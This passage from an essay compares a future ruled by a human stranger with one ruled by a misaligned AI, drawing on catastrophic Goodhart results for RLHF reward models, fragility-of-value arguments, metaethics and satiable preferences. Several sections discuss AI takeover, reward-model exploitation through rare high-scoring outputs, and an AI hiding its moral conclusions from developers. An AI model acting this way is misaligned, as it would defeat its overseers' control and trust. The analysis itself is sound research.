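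| Futures the chooser will accept | Evaluator chooses | Ruler chooses, normal difference | Ruler chooses, heavy-tailed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% | 2.67 | 1.88 (71%) | 0.20 (8%) |
| Best 0.01% | 3.96 | 2.80 (71%) | 0.02 (0.5%) |
| Best one in a million | 4.95 | 3.50 (71%) | 0.002 (0.04%) |

With a heavy-tailed difference, a more selective ruler is worse for the evaluator. A normally distributed score exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ tries, while the heavy-tailed difference exceeds 10 once in a hundred. So when the ruler scores a future above 10, the reason is almost always the difference. Since the difference is unrelated to what the evaluator wants, such a future is hardly better for the evaluator than one picked at random.

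Kwa and colleagues proved general versions of both results. If the error in a score is independent of true value, and the error's tail is heavy enough and sufficiently heavier than true value's, selecting for ever higher scores brings expected true value back down to that of a random option, which they call "catastrophic Goodhart". If the error's tail is thin enough and true value has no upper limit, the same selection makes expected true value grow without limit.

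They mainly studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to earn a high score from a second model trained to predict human judgements. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty may not protect against error when scores are heavy-tailed. A model can behave almost exactly as it did before and still reach an enormous average score by very rarely producing an output with an extremely high score. For example, an output that scores a million adds 10 to the average if it appears once in every 100,000 outputs. Similar behaviour in nearly all cases is therefore weak evidence that two agents would choose similar futures.

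They also looked for heavy tails in two scoring models that developers had trained for this purpose. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings that a chat model had written. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though the results for one model on random strings were ambiguous. They take this as evidence, but not proof, that the errors in these scores have thin tails. But they note that heavy tails are common in the real world and that future sources of reward might have them.

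Sampling might miss rare extremes, so they searched for strings that one of the scoring models would score as highly as possible. The chat model had a less than 1 in 10⁵⁸⁰ chance of writing the highest-scoring string they found. Even so, the string's score was not very high, and a chat model that produced it 1% of the time would have raised its average score by less than 0.03. This is mildly reassuring about this particular scoring model.

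The search also exposes a weakness in Grace's analogy. A face generator produces typical faces, and she is right that they nearly always have noses. But a ruler looks for the future with the highest score. To test whether a system had learned what a good face is, we would have to ask it for the best face in an astronomically large set, and it might pick a pattern that exploits an error in its judgement. Her evidence shows that learned concepts can be accurate for typical cases, but the extremal Goodhart argument is about atypical ones.

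None of this quite proves the extremal Goodhart argument. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post about the same type of model, covers regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for a lucky error. In that model, the error is independent of value, so the worst result is a random future. The extremal version, in which pursuing one goal uses up what another goal needs, is closer to what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice. The result could be worse than their model suggests if a ruler's favourite things compete with the evaluator's for matter and energy, or better if people's extreme enthusiasms tend to be for things that others also like.

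Heavy tails in the difference hurt the evaluator only when they are heavier than the tails of the evaluator's own values. If the evaluator's score has the same heavy-tailed distribution as the difference, then the evaluator enormously values about half of the futures that the ruler scores very highly, and finds the other half ordinary. The average retained share is again about 71% when the ruler is very selective, but it now averages two very different outcomes that are about equally likely.

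Nobody seems to have measured these tails for the values of people or of AI systems. There is some reason to expect thinner tails between two humans. A person who feels several things at once, as Alexander does, would recoil from a universe of drugged rats even if a theory they held gave it a very high score. An AI with several human-like reactions might recoil too, but one that relied on a single learned score would have no other reaction to stop it. A human fanatic who had suppressed every feeling except one would pose the same danger.

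### Why most futures might capture little value

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that most achievable value lies in a narrow range of futures. It calls a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. The essay imagines a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives, there is no war, and nature flourishes. Even this future might fall far short, because it might be tiny compared with what the galaxies could support, or because its people might have the wrong idea of wellbeing or treat digital minds much less well than they could.

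One of its models resembles the model of complementary goods. The value of the future is a product of independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48. Each factor still averages a half, so much of the loss comes from multiplying them.

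This is a model of futures that nobody steers well. The comparison between a stranger and an AI depends on how well each would do on the factors the evaluator cares about. Suppose the stranger scores 0.8 on each of the five factors and the AI scores 0.2. The stranger's future is then worth 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the AI's is worth 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. Multiplying the factors makes both futures worse, but it also turns the stranger's fourfold advantage on each factor into an overall advantage of about a thousandfold.

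The number of factors matters a great deal. With 50, the stranger's future is worth about 0.001% of the ideal. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* notes that if there are hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth 10⁻²⁰ of a nearly ideal one. The stranger's future would be worth about that little with 200 factors. The evaluator should ask whether they really care about hundreds of independent things, such that a shortfall in any one reduces the value of the whole future, or whether a few broad ones, such as happiness and freedom, cover most of them.

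The essay's other argument concerns views on which value is proportional to resources. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even a civilisation that used all the galaxies could still miss most of the possible value, because some uses of resources may be far better than nearly all the others. As evidence, Forethought mentions preliminary surveys of people's best experiences. In one, more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. These reports suggest that the best experiences are far better than ordinary ones, but they don't show how much two people would disagree about which are best. If the stranger and the evaluator would recognise the same experiences as extraordinary, the rarity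 of the best uses is less of an obstacle to the stranger.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because people try to build things that fly. A narrow target is hard to hit for an agent that isn't aiming at it, so an AI with unrelated goals will almost certainly miss. A human stranger might aim at something near the target, though Forethought warns that even a few remaining disagreements could lose most of the value.

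*No Easy Eutopia* argues that most views with an upper limit on value also face these problems. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, which is vast and may contain many other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that value is still roughly proportional to resources. If the limit applies to what humanity contributes, and good and bad things count separately, a single star system's worth of bad things could cancel half the value of everything good in the reachable universe. Some views of this kind put no limit on how much bad things count, and on these a mostly benevolent ruler with a few grudges could produce a worse future than an AI that created nothing. The views that are easiest to satisfy subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. The essay argues that these are implausible, partly because a tiny change in the balance could turn a future no better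 than extinction into a nearly ideal one.

For an anti-realist, calling a view "implausible" has to mean that the evaluator, on reflection, would not want to value things that way. Someone who isn't troubled by the sudden jump makes no factual error by keeping such a view, and for that person a wide range of futures will be nearly as good as the best. So the essay can't show that every evaluator would lose most of the value under a stranger's values, though it does show that people who think their standards are easy to satisfy may not have noticed some of the consequences of those standards.

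A narrow target doesn't make the future almost worthless in expectation either. Forethought reports that William MacAskill, who wrote *No Easy Eutopia* with Fin Moorhouse, once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. Arguments about moral agreement and compromise moved him closer to 10%, and he later settled on 5–10%. But in the two essays, the most likely route to a mostly great future is trade or compromise among people with different values, and a single ruler has nobody to bargain with.

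### When fragility condemns both, only the AI, or neither

The fragility argument counts against both futures if the stranger and the AI would each choose something that the evaluator rates near zero. This could happen if the evaluator rates a future by multiplying its scores on many independent factors, since nobody else is likely to do well on all of them. It could also happen if the evaluator's values are proportional to resources, very few things satisfy them, and whoever controls the future prefers something else. The same could happen if the difference between the evaluator's values and each agent's is heavy-tailed and both agents search widely enough. Even then, the two futures needn't be equally bad. If the stranger's future scored 0.8 on each of 50 factors and the AI's scored 0.2, both products would be near zero, but 0.8⁵⁰ is vastly greater than 0.2⁵⁰.

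The fragility argument counts only against the AI if the evaluator's goods complement one another and the stranger gives each of them some weight while the AI leaves one out. It also counts only against the AI if human disagreements have thin tails and the AI's disagreements with us have heavy ones. But if the evaluator's goods include other people's happiness, and the AI has learned to care about it while the stranger in power lacks compassion, the argument counts only against the stranger.

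How hard each agent optimises matters too. Carlsmith notes that even a mild pursuit of paperclips creates very little that humans value. Agents with similar values, such as two utilitarians who maximise total and average wellbeing respectively, will tend to act alike until one of them searches among very unusual options. If neither the stranger nor the AI searched that far, an AI with thoroughly alien aims would still ruin the future, and the stranger probably would not. But a human ruler could use superintelligent AI systems to search, so we can't assume that only the AI would go to extremes.

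The fragility argument counts against neither future if both agents' ratings stay close to the evaluator's even for very unusual futures, or if an AI learns all the evaluator's goods and gets only the weights somewhat wrong. Carlsmith worries that imagining paperclips makes this seem less likely than it is. He suggests imagining instead an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. It is much less clear how much optimisation it would take for this AI to behave very differently from one with the right concepts. He also says he would not be surprised if the futures that various humans would consider best were "pretty great" by his own standard. This is only a hazy intuition, and it concerns the values that they and he would hold after reflection, which may not be the values a ruler has on taking power.

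## Present values or values after reflection: which anti-realist standard is used

An evaluator can judge the stranger's future by the evaluator's present values or by the values the evaluator would hold after years of learning and thought. The stranger also has present values and values they would hold after reflection, and two people who agree about everything today might disagree badly after reflection. Anti-realism does not determine which standard to use. Philosophers have proposed several, and the evaluator's distance from a human stranger and from an alien AI depends on the standard chosen.

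### Present attitudes, and desires that people want to have

The simplest standard is whatever the evaluator approves of now. It is easy to apply, but it gives a lot of weight to ignorance and first impressions. Someone who believes that fish feel nothing may approve of a future with trillions of farmed fish, but would be appalled to learn that the fish were suffering. First impressions probably favour the stranger, because a ruler with human tastes would build things that look familiar. A galaxy of slow, many-limbed creatures might repel an evaluator at first, even if the evaluator would think their lives wonderful after getting to know them. Present attitudes can also make the stranger seem closer than they are, because two people don't yet disagree about a question that neither has considered.

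In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989), the philosopher David Lewis set out a standard that corrects for some of this. He defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, and nothing else counts as one. Nolan (2021) explains the terms in *What Would Lewis Do?* To value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who longs for a cigarette but wishes the longing would go away does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when the person is imaginatively acquainted with the thing, which roughly means picturing as fully as possible what it would be like.

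Lewis says his theory has to answer the question "Who are 'we'?" If every human would respond in the same way after imagining something fully, the stranger and the evaluator would share the same values under ideal conditions, and the only danger would be that the stranger never does the imagining. But Lewis doesn't rely on people being so alike. Nolan explains that who "we" are may depend on how widely people share these dispositions, and that at the extreme, someone who calls a thing valuable may be speaking only for himself. Neither a wide nor a narrow reading of "we" brings people's values closer together. If "we" covers all humans, honesty is not a value if even one person would not value it under ideal conditions. If it covers only those who would respond as the speaker does, the stranger may not be included.

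An AI is even less likely to be one of them. A language model may describe a toothache accurately without being disposed to want the pain to stop, and Lewis's test concerns the disposition. The evaluator can still apply the test to an AI's future without asking what the AI values. The evaluator would have to imagine the lives of whatever creatures the AI had made as fully as possible, then ask, "Would I want to want such lives to exist?" Human imagination may not be good enough for minds very unlike ours.

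Michael Smith (1989), in the same symposium as Lewis, defends a version with no such "we". He suggests that there may be principles of reason that take us from facts about a situation to conclusions about what is desirable. One candidate is that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is desirable, other things being equal. If this principle is valid, every rational creature who reasons by it will want to relieve pain. The stranger and the AI would both come to care about suffering if they reasoned well enough, and an AI that didn't would be making a mistake. Smith grants that there may be no valid principles of this kind. In that case, he says, we might conclude that all moral judgements are false, or accept a relativistic theory.

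Smith also describes how people with no such principles to appeal to might regard outsiders. People who care about etiquette don't think that someone who ignores it has made an error. They say "He isn't one of us" and avoid him. Smith finds this attitude alarming in some contexts. An anti-realist evaluator can take much the same attitude to a paperclip maximiser, although nobody could avoid an AI that controlled everything.

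### Coherent eccentrics and parties to an agreement

Sharon Street, a philosopher who defends a view called constructivism, uses coherence as the test. She holds that a person has a reason to do something when it follows from the person's other values and the facts. In a 2009 paper she considered "ideally coherent eccentrics", imaginary people whose values are bizarre but who have made no factual or logical mistake. Derek Parfit invented one who cares about pleasure and pain in the usual way except on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Another is a perfectly consistent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. Street accepts that these characters have no reason to change, though most philosophers who discuss them want to say that they do.

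*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, discusses a version of the Tuesday case in which the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets the operation he scheduled. Street points out that the man's earlier and later selves would then be in conflict, with the earlier ones plotting to make sure that the Tuesday self suffers. A ruler whose values change over a long reign could be in the same position, and might take steps to stop a later self from undoing their work.

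Coherence alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the stranger's values will be close to the evaluator's. A cruel person who thinks carefully may become a more consistent sadist. On Street's account, if the two people's values are close, it is because evolution and upbringing gave them similar values to start with. Charles Darwin speculated that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, sisters would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. An AI has had neither the bees' history nor ours. It could be an ideally coherent eccentric, with values that are fully consistent but strange to us, and no argument would be guaranteed to change them.

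A fourth standard ties morality to a group. In *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), the Spanish edition of his 1975 paper "Moral Relativism Defended", the philosopher Gilbert Harman argues that morality arises when people implicitly agree on how to treat one another. Each intends to keep to certain principles on the understanding that the others do too. He compares "wrong" to "large". A dog may be large for a chihuahua but not for a dog, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is large without comparing it to something. Likewise, an act can be wrong relative to one agreement but not another.

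Harman limits this claim to what he calls inner judgements, such as the judgement that someone ought not to have done something. These imply that the person had a reason to act differently, and that the speaker and the audience endorse that reason. In one of his examples, intelligent beings from outer space land on Earth with no concern for human life. The fact that an action would hurt us gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to attack us, though we would call them terrible enemies and resist or even destroy them.

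Harman puts some humans on the same side of the line as the aliens. He imagines a contented employee of a company of assassins, brought up to respect the "family" and despise everyone else, who is on his way to kill a bank manager. Moral arguments would only make him laugh. Harman says that we can call the assassin a criminal, but that it would be a misuse of language to say he ought not to kill the manager. He thinks the same of Hitler, and says that "it was wrong of Hitler" sounds too weak because Hitler seems beyond the reach of the considerations behind the judgement. An AI that had really come to accept human rules, and meant to keep them as long as others did, could therefore be inside the evaluator's agreement, even though a human ruler could be as far outside it as the beings from space.

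Power makes the agreement less secure in either case. Harman suggests that people think harming others is worse than failing to help them because the agreement is a bargain between the strong and the weak. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, but the rich and strong gain less from a rule of mutual aid. A ruler whom nobody can harm gains little from either rule and would probably keep the agreement only if keeping it had become part of their character.

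Harman's relativism covers claims that someone ought to do something, but not claims that something ought to be the case, so being outside an agreement doesn't settle how good a future would be. The evaluator can say that it would be terrible for the beings from space to kill everyone, while denying that the beings would be acting wrongly. Ranking the two futures requires judging what ought to be the case, so the evaluator still has to choose between present and reflective values.

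### When reflection changes the distance

Two invented cases show how much this choice can matter. Clara is the evaluator and Hugh is the ruler. Both love wild places, oppose factory farming and give to the same animal shelter. Both believe that pain matters wherever it occurs, and that wild nature is good and people should leave it alone. These beliefs conflict, because most wild animals die young and many die painfully, but neither Clara nor Hugh has noticed.

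Suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide between settlements and wilderness. At present, Clara and Hugh both think that settlements and wilderness are worth little without each other, and they score a future by the square root of the product of the two amounts. Each would therefore give 50 units to each use. After reflection, Clara keeps her belief about pain and gives up the one about nature. She now values a unit of settlement at 1 and a unit of wilderness at −0.5, so her best future is 100 units of settlement. Hugh keeps his belief about nature and decides that pain in the wild is not bad. He chooses 20 units of settlement and 80 of wilderness.

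In the other case the evaluator is Felix, who wants as many good lives as possible and would still want this after reflection. The ruler, Edmund, believes that a god has commanded constant praise and the punishment of heretics. He spends 60 units on praise, 30 on good lives and 10 on prisons. Felix is indifferent to the praise and counts each unit of prison as −3, so the total is worth zero to Felix. If Edmund came to believe there were no such commands, he would put 90 units into good lives and 10 into cathedrals, which he would still find beautiful.

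| Ruler and standard | Share if the ruler acts on present values | Share if the ruler acts on reflective values |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh, by Clara's present values | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Hugh, by Clara's reflective values | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Edmund, by Felix's values | 0.00 | 0.90 |

Clara's and Hugh's values are as close today as two people's can be, but after reflection each would dread the other's rule. Felix's and Edmund's values are far apart today but would be close after reflection. If an AI's future had a retained share of 0.05 in each case, Felix would prefer the AI to Edmund if Edmund never reflected, but would strongly prefer Edmund to the AI if he did. Clara, judging by her reflective values, would prefer Hugh to the AI only if Hugh stayed as he is.

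Edmund's values depended on a claim about the world, which he could correct by reflecting on the evidence. Reflection couldn't settle Hugh's case in the same way, because two of his values conflicted and no fact determined which he should give up.

### Whether reflection brings people together

Nate Soares hopes that people will mostly turn out like Felix and Edmund. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, he argues that a small group may have to take drastic action to prevent an AI catastrophe, but that it must not then impose its own moral opinions. It should instead hand the future to a process that leaves room for moral growth. To show the danger of imposing one group's morals, he asks readers to imagine that the ancient Romans had fixed theirs in place forever. If the group hands over the future properly, he says, it shouldn't matter who did it, because there should be a "path-independent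 attractor-well", an outcome that different people would reach from different starting points.

One such process is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which, roughly, an AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and then acts on that. Soares guesses that it would make little or no difference whether an AI did this for him alone or for all humanity. His own extrapolated wishes would include fairness and letting humanity choose its future, so an AI that followed them would probably consult everyone else.

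His readers disagreed about this at length. One defended convergence by arguing that people who reflected would probably agree about whether slavery is wrong. They might never agree about chocolate and vanilla ice cream, but they wouldn't need to, since each could eat what they liked. This reader thought Catholics would give up their religion on reflection because it is false, so a Catholic and a utilitarian might eventually want similar things even though their doctrines recommend very different worlds. The reader added that human brains are very similar, that people have already converged a good deal on morality while living in conditions far from those they evolved in, and that trade can settle some of the remaining conflicts.

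Many of these points help less when there is a single ruler. The ice-cream argument works only if someone lets each person choose, and the argument from trade works only if people have something to offer. The convergence about slavery is more useful, but it happened among people who lived together and argued with one another. Some of it may have come from imitation or conquest, whereas a ruler who reflects alone would have only the arguments.

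Another reader denied that reflection has a single attractor. This reader thought it has many stopping points for nearly every person, group or AI design, and that where someone stops depends on where they begin. The reader also thought there is no neutral way to reflect, because somebody has to decide which information people should receive, in what order, and which changes of mind count as improvements, and those decisions express values too. For instance, an AI might work out a person's wishes by modelling their reactions to very extreme experiences, and reach conclusions that nobody today would accept. This didn't especially trouble the reader, who thought many of the endpoints would be good, much as a favourite beef stew and a thirty-course modernist meal can both be good.

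The dispute can be pictured as a ball rolling down a landscape. Starting values are points on a line, with a ridge at 0 and valleys at −1 and 1, and reflection moves everyone downhill. People who start at 0.1 and 0.9 both end at 1, while people who start at −0.05 and 0.05 are nearly identical but end up 2 units apart. An AI that starts at 3 also ends at 1, so after reflection an evaluator who started at 0.05 agrees with the AI and not with the person who started at −0.05. If Soares is right, human values lie in one wide valley, but his critic thinks there are many valleys. Nobody has determined the landscape's actual shape, and an AI might not be on it at all.

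The order in which someone thinks about things can determine which values they hold after reflection. If Hugh had watched a film about starving deer before he read his first book on wilderness, he might have given up the same belief that Clara did. An anti-realist can fault either order only by standards that Hugh holds, such as a wish that his values not depend on what he happened to see first.

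Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* also doubts that reflection would lead people to converge if there are no moral facts. Only their starting attitudes and ways of reasoning could then draw them towards the same view, and they could settle on very many different ones. They may still agree if their starting attitudes are alike, but that agreement would be a fact about human psychology and couldn't be taken for granted in an AI.

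### Whose reflection to trust

Greenblatt and Barnett disagreed about whether to use present values or values after reflection. Greenblatt calls his position moral quasi-realism. In philosophy the term usually refers to a different view, which explains how people who deny moral facts can still speak as if there were some. Greenblatt means that the good is whatever he would think good after a process of reflection that doesn't go badly wrong. He finds a weak version of this very intuitive, because people would do better things if they thought more about what would be good. For example, they might learn how evolution produced some of their present biases.

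That claim is about one person, but Greenblatt also expects people who reflect and become much smarter to converge to some extent, with his own views ending up in a cluster that has reasonable support. He bases this on broad intuitions and what he calls vague historical analysis, and says he isn't hugely confident. When Barnett objected that most people reject total utilitarianism, Greenblatt replied that many of the intuitions behind that rejection may be biases that thoughtful people would drop.

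Barnett replied that if reflection shapes final values so much, it's unclear why humans have to do the reflecting. Someone happy for future humans to reflect on their behalf should be open to letting many other beings do it, including AIs that start with different preferences but would reach the same ethical views. Barnett himself puts little value on moral reflection, because he doubts that most ways of reflecting lead to roughly the same conclusions.

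Greenblatt accepted part of this. He would be happy with an AI's reflection if it ended in the same place, and he likes the view less the more the result depends on accidents. But this creates a difficulty for him. Suppose reflection removes the same fraction of any initial difference in values. If it removes 99%, both the stranger and the AI end up close to the evaluator, and there is much less reason to insist on the human. If it removes only 10%, it matters a lot that the human started closer, but the evaluator can't rely on reflection to correct a bad human ruler's values.

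He could avoid this problem by arguing that reflection reduces differences between humans more than differences between humans and AIs, and there is some reason to believe this. If many human disagreements rest on false beliefs, as Alexander thinks, then learning the facts will reduce them. A paperclip maximiser may already have every fact right, so learning more would not change its values. Humans also tend to share the feelings that make certain arguments persuasive. Someone who hates being in pain can ask why another person's pain should matter less, but that question would not persuade a mind that has never been bothered by anything.

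How far this applies to a real AI depends on its training. An AI that learned from human writing has encountered most human moral arguments and may find the same ones convincing that humans do. Training could also damage its ability to reflect. If an AI took seriously the possibility that moral facts exist and conflict with its developers' wishes, developers who reward agreement might teach it to avoid that line of thought or keep its conclusions to itself. Such an AI could write excellent moral philosophy on request without ever applying it to its own aims.

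So Barnett is right that an appeal to reflection doesn't by itself favour the human. Greenblatt can reply that humans share starting points and make errors that reflection can correct, but both are matters of degree, and he offers only intuitions about how much humans share and how much reflection would correct.

### Reflective values that may not be well defined

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, doubts that there is always a definite answer to what someone would value after reflection. He criticises subjectivists who assume that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is well defined for everyone and have no backup plan if it isn't. He calls morality "real but under-defined", meaning that some answers to moral questions are clearly wrong and several are plausible, but no single one is correct.

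He illustrates the problem with a dialogue between Bob, a moral realist, and the superintelligent AI that Bob built. Bob asks the AI to do the most good. It offers to work out what he would come to value if he had ample time to think and could talk to the best philosophers in history. Bob refuses because he wants what is objectively good, not his own opinion, but the AI can't find a definite meaning in that request. Bob then asks it to choose a method for him. It warns him that its choice might depend on when he asked, how long it thought, and arbitrary facts about how it was built. It explains that it couldn't reach any interesting philosophical conclusions without some contested assumptions about how to reason.

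The fictional dialogue illustrates a real difficulty for an evaluator who uses their reflective values as a standard. If Clara could reasonably have resolved her conflict either as she did or as Hugh did, she has two possible sets of reflective values. The reflective Hugh's future has a retained share of 1 by one set and −0.20 by the other. If the AI's share is 0.05 by both, Clara's reflective values don't determine whether the reflective Hugh or the AI is closer to her. She could still rank two futures when every way of reflecting that she accepts puts them in the same order. Nearly all of them would probably rank an empty universe below a free and happy one.

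On Gloor's view, some conclusions are better than others. He says a 14-year-old who adopts Ayn Rand's philosophy after reading one of her books can be making a philosophical mistake. But he also thinks people don't have to wait until they are better informed to hold firm values. Forming a conviction may feel more like discovering who one is than like making a choice, and some people already know their central values well enough to act on them.

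A critic asked Gloor why anybody would settle such things now. The critic argued that people a thousand years ago would have been unwise to fix their assumptions about how to reason, and that better tools might soon show what a person would conclude after a hundred years of thought. Gloor asked in reply what would happen if a much cleverer version of the critic saw more considerations but still found the overall picture disorienting. Waiting also has drawbacks, and Gloor doubts that he would have worked as hard, or noticed as many important considerations, if he had stayed unsure what he cared about. The critic's advice seems better for someone about to gain permanent control of the future, who can't correct a mistake later and has little reason to hurry. Gloor's reply is stronger for an evaluator who has to choose between two futures now and can't first find out what they would conclude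 after reflection.

### A ruler who could reflect and a ruler who would

The values a stranger would hold under ideal conditions affect the future only if the stranger acts on them. Lewis's definition describes how people are disposed to respond, and a person can have a disposition all their life without ever meeting the conditions that bring it out. An afternoon's reading may be enough to give Edmund values that Felix would love, but Edmund will never do that reading if he thinks doubt is a sin.

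Let *q* be the chance that the ruler reflects well and then acts on the result. The expected retained share is

*q* × (share under reflective values) + (1 − *q*) × (share under present values).

For Edmund this is 0.90*q*, so Felix should prefer him to an AI worth 0.05 if *q* is above about 6%. For Hugh, by Clara's reflective values, it is 0.25 − 0.45*q*, so she should prefer him only if *q* is below about 44%. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of ruler this is can't assume that more reflection would help.

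Soares gives reasons to expect a high *q* among researchers who are trying to avoid a catastrophe. He thinks most people would rather leave room for moral growth than fix their present morals in place, and that willingness to give up control tends to go with the ability to save the world. As far as he knows, these researchers are all looking for ways not to leave their own mark on the future. A person who seized power in order to keep it has already shown the opposite inclination.

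Even a ruler who is willing to reflect could do it badly. Gloor expects that giving people AI systems to help them reflect will probably go poorly, although he thinks reflection has no single correct endpoint. An overly agreeable assistant might gradually lead a ruler to conclusions that the ruler would have rejected at the start. His critic fears that giving godlike power to unreflective people whose values drift could be as catastrophic as an AI takeover, since in both cases something close to random values would shape the universe.

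The distinction between present values and values after reflection also applies to the AI. A misaligned AI could probably think about ethics better than any human, but it might have a strong reason not to let this change its aims. If it now wants paperclips, for example, coming to want something else would lead to fewer paperclips. Some humans guard their convictions in the same way, but many also want to become better people and would welcome a change that made them kinder. An AI would have a similar wish only if training had given it one.

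## Why closer values do not always give a better outcome

A ruler can disagree with the evaluator about nearly everything and still leave a good future behind, provided that the ruler's wants can be satisfied with few resources. Many human wants concern a person's own life, such as food, health, comfort and a fine house. A tiny part of one planet's wealth would satisfy most of them. A ruler who wanted nothing else could leave almost the whole universe for other people to use.

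### Wants that a ruler can satisfy

Forethought gives a version of this argument in *Convergence and Compromise*. Most people care about themselves and, at least a little, about others. Each extra unit of resources they spend on themselves usually benefits them less than the one before, while the value they see in helping others falls more slowly or not at all. Once someone is rich enough, helping others should therefore be the better use of nearly all their additional resources.

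A model in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* shows what could go wrong. A ruler has $100 trillion and can buy three things for $1 a unit. "Basics" are food, shelter and luxuries. "Self-sims" are simulations of the ruler, which nobody else values. "Consensium" is something everybody values, perhaps new civilisations full of flourishing people. Calling the amounts *x*, *y* and *g*, the ruler's satisfaction is

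√*x* + 0.025*y* + 0.000000000005*g*.

An extra dollar of basics adds 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 0.025 when *x* reaches 400. The ruler therefore spends $400 on basics and the rest of the $100 trillion on self-sims. The ruler's ordinary wants saturate after very little spending, but nobody else gains anything.

Without self-sims, and with each dollar of consensium adding 0.001, the ruler stops buying basics at $250,000 and spends more than 99.9999% of the money on things that everybody values. This ruler isn't especially kind, since the second dollar spent on basics still matters to them hundreds of times more than a dollar spent on consensium. They spend so much on what everybody values because they have no other selfish want that keeps its value as they spend more on it.

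So the evaluator needs to know whether the ruler has any selfish want that doesn't saturate. Forethought thinks such wants are coherent. Someone might find 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, collect galaxies as a hobby, or want ever more shrines to their own image.

In the discussion of Davidson's note, one commenter argued that even ordinary needs never run out. Two hundred years ago, people would have laughed at the idea that air conditioning was a necessity, and a billionaire may now see staff to clean the mansion as one. The commenter suggested that people get logarithmic utility from wealth, which means that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. Each extra dollar therefore adds less than the one before, but always adds something.

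Whether this is bad news depends on what else the ruler cares about. Suppose the ruler gets *a* × ln(*x*) utility from spending *x* on themselves, and *b* from each unit spent on others. An extra unit for themselves is worth *a*/*x*, which drops below *b* once *x* passes *a*/*b*. After that, every unit goes to others, even though the ruler would still gain from more luxury. If concern for others is logarithmic too, the ruler splits resources between self and others in the same ratio at every level of wealth. Forethought thinks fixed shares match how people usually behave today. If the ruler doesn't care about others at all, *b* is zero and the ruler keeps everything.

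The desire to stay alive might also never saturate. One commenter on Davidson's note thought that power-seeking people rarely have strong preferences about other galaxies, so the worst part of a dictator's universe would be the part the dictator could see. Another replied that power-seekers would have a good reason to take the distant parts too, because they could send out self-replicating probes to turn all reachable matter into stores of energy and so put off their death for as long as physics allows.

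Spare resources help people only if the ruler lets people use them, and a ruler might not want people around. The first commenter in the exchange about needs thought this unlikely, because most human desires beyond the physical ones concern other humans. Wanting unconditional love and wanting everyone to cower in fear both require other people to exist. The second commenter answered that developers could make AIs funnier, more attractive, friendlier and braver than any human, and that an uncaring dictator might prefer them as companions. The first commenter still guessed that people have a deep need for other humans. Even if that is right, it would do little good for people whom a ruler keeps in order to be feared.

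### Whether an AI's aims could saturate

An AI's values could saturate too. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes that companies train AI systems so that each extra unit of resources matters less to them, whatever their final aims. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. It might still want paperclips, but it would care much more about getting its first million than its second. The hope is that it would accept a modest, safe deal with humans instead of gambling on a takeover. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper, one author was unsure whether training could make superintelligent systems reliably risk-averse, especially in situations very unlike their training.

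Some AIs might accidentally have wants that are easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider granting such wants, so that the AI has less reason to work against its developers. The central example is an AI that mostly wants to help but also has a drive to score well, which makes its safety work sloppy. If its developers satisfied that drive, the AI might concentrate on the work.

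That AI can't yet overpower anyone, whereas the AI in the comparison has already seized power. An AI content with little would have had less reason to risk a takeover, so a takeover is evidence that the AI wanted a lot. Even a small want can take a lot of resources to protect. An AI that wanted only to keep one high score forever might use a galaxy's worth of matter to guard it, for the same reason that a ruler might turn the stars into stores of energy.

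If the AI needed only one star system and didn't mind what people did with the rest, an evaluator whose values are proportional to resources could get a retained share close to 1, even if they had nothing in common with the AI. A human who shared most of the evaluator's tastes but wanted to own every galaxy might leave them with almost nothing.

### Indifference and hostility

An alien AI typically has no feelings about people. It might kill them because they are in the way or because it wants their atoms, but it would gain nothing from making them unhappy. A human ruler, however, can want some people to suffer.

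Suppose an evaluator wants knowledge, music, wild places and happy people, and values a unit of resources spent on any of them at 1. The ruler also wants the first three, but wants everyone who rejects the ruler's ideology to suffer. The AI wants none of the four, so the ruler is much closer to the evaluator by a count of shared values. Out of 100 units, the ruler spends 25 on each of the three shared goods and 25 on torment, which the evaluator values at −10 per unit. The total is 75 − 250 = −175, a retained share of −1.75, while the AI's universe of paperclips has a share of 0. With this spending, the ruler's future is worse than an empty universe whenever a unit of torment is more than three times as bad as a unit of music is good.

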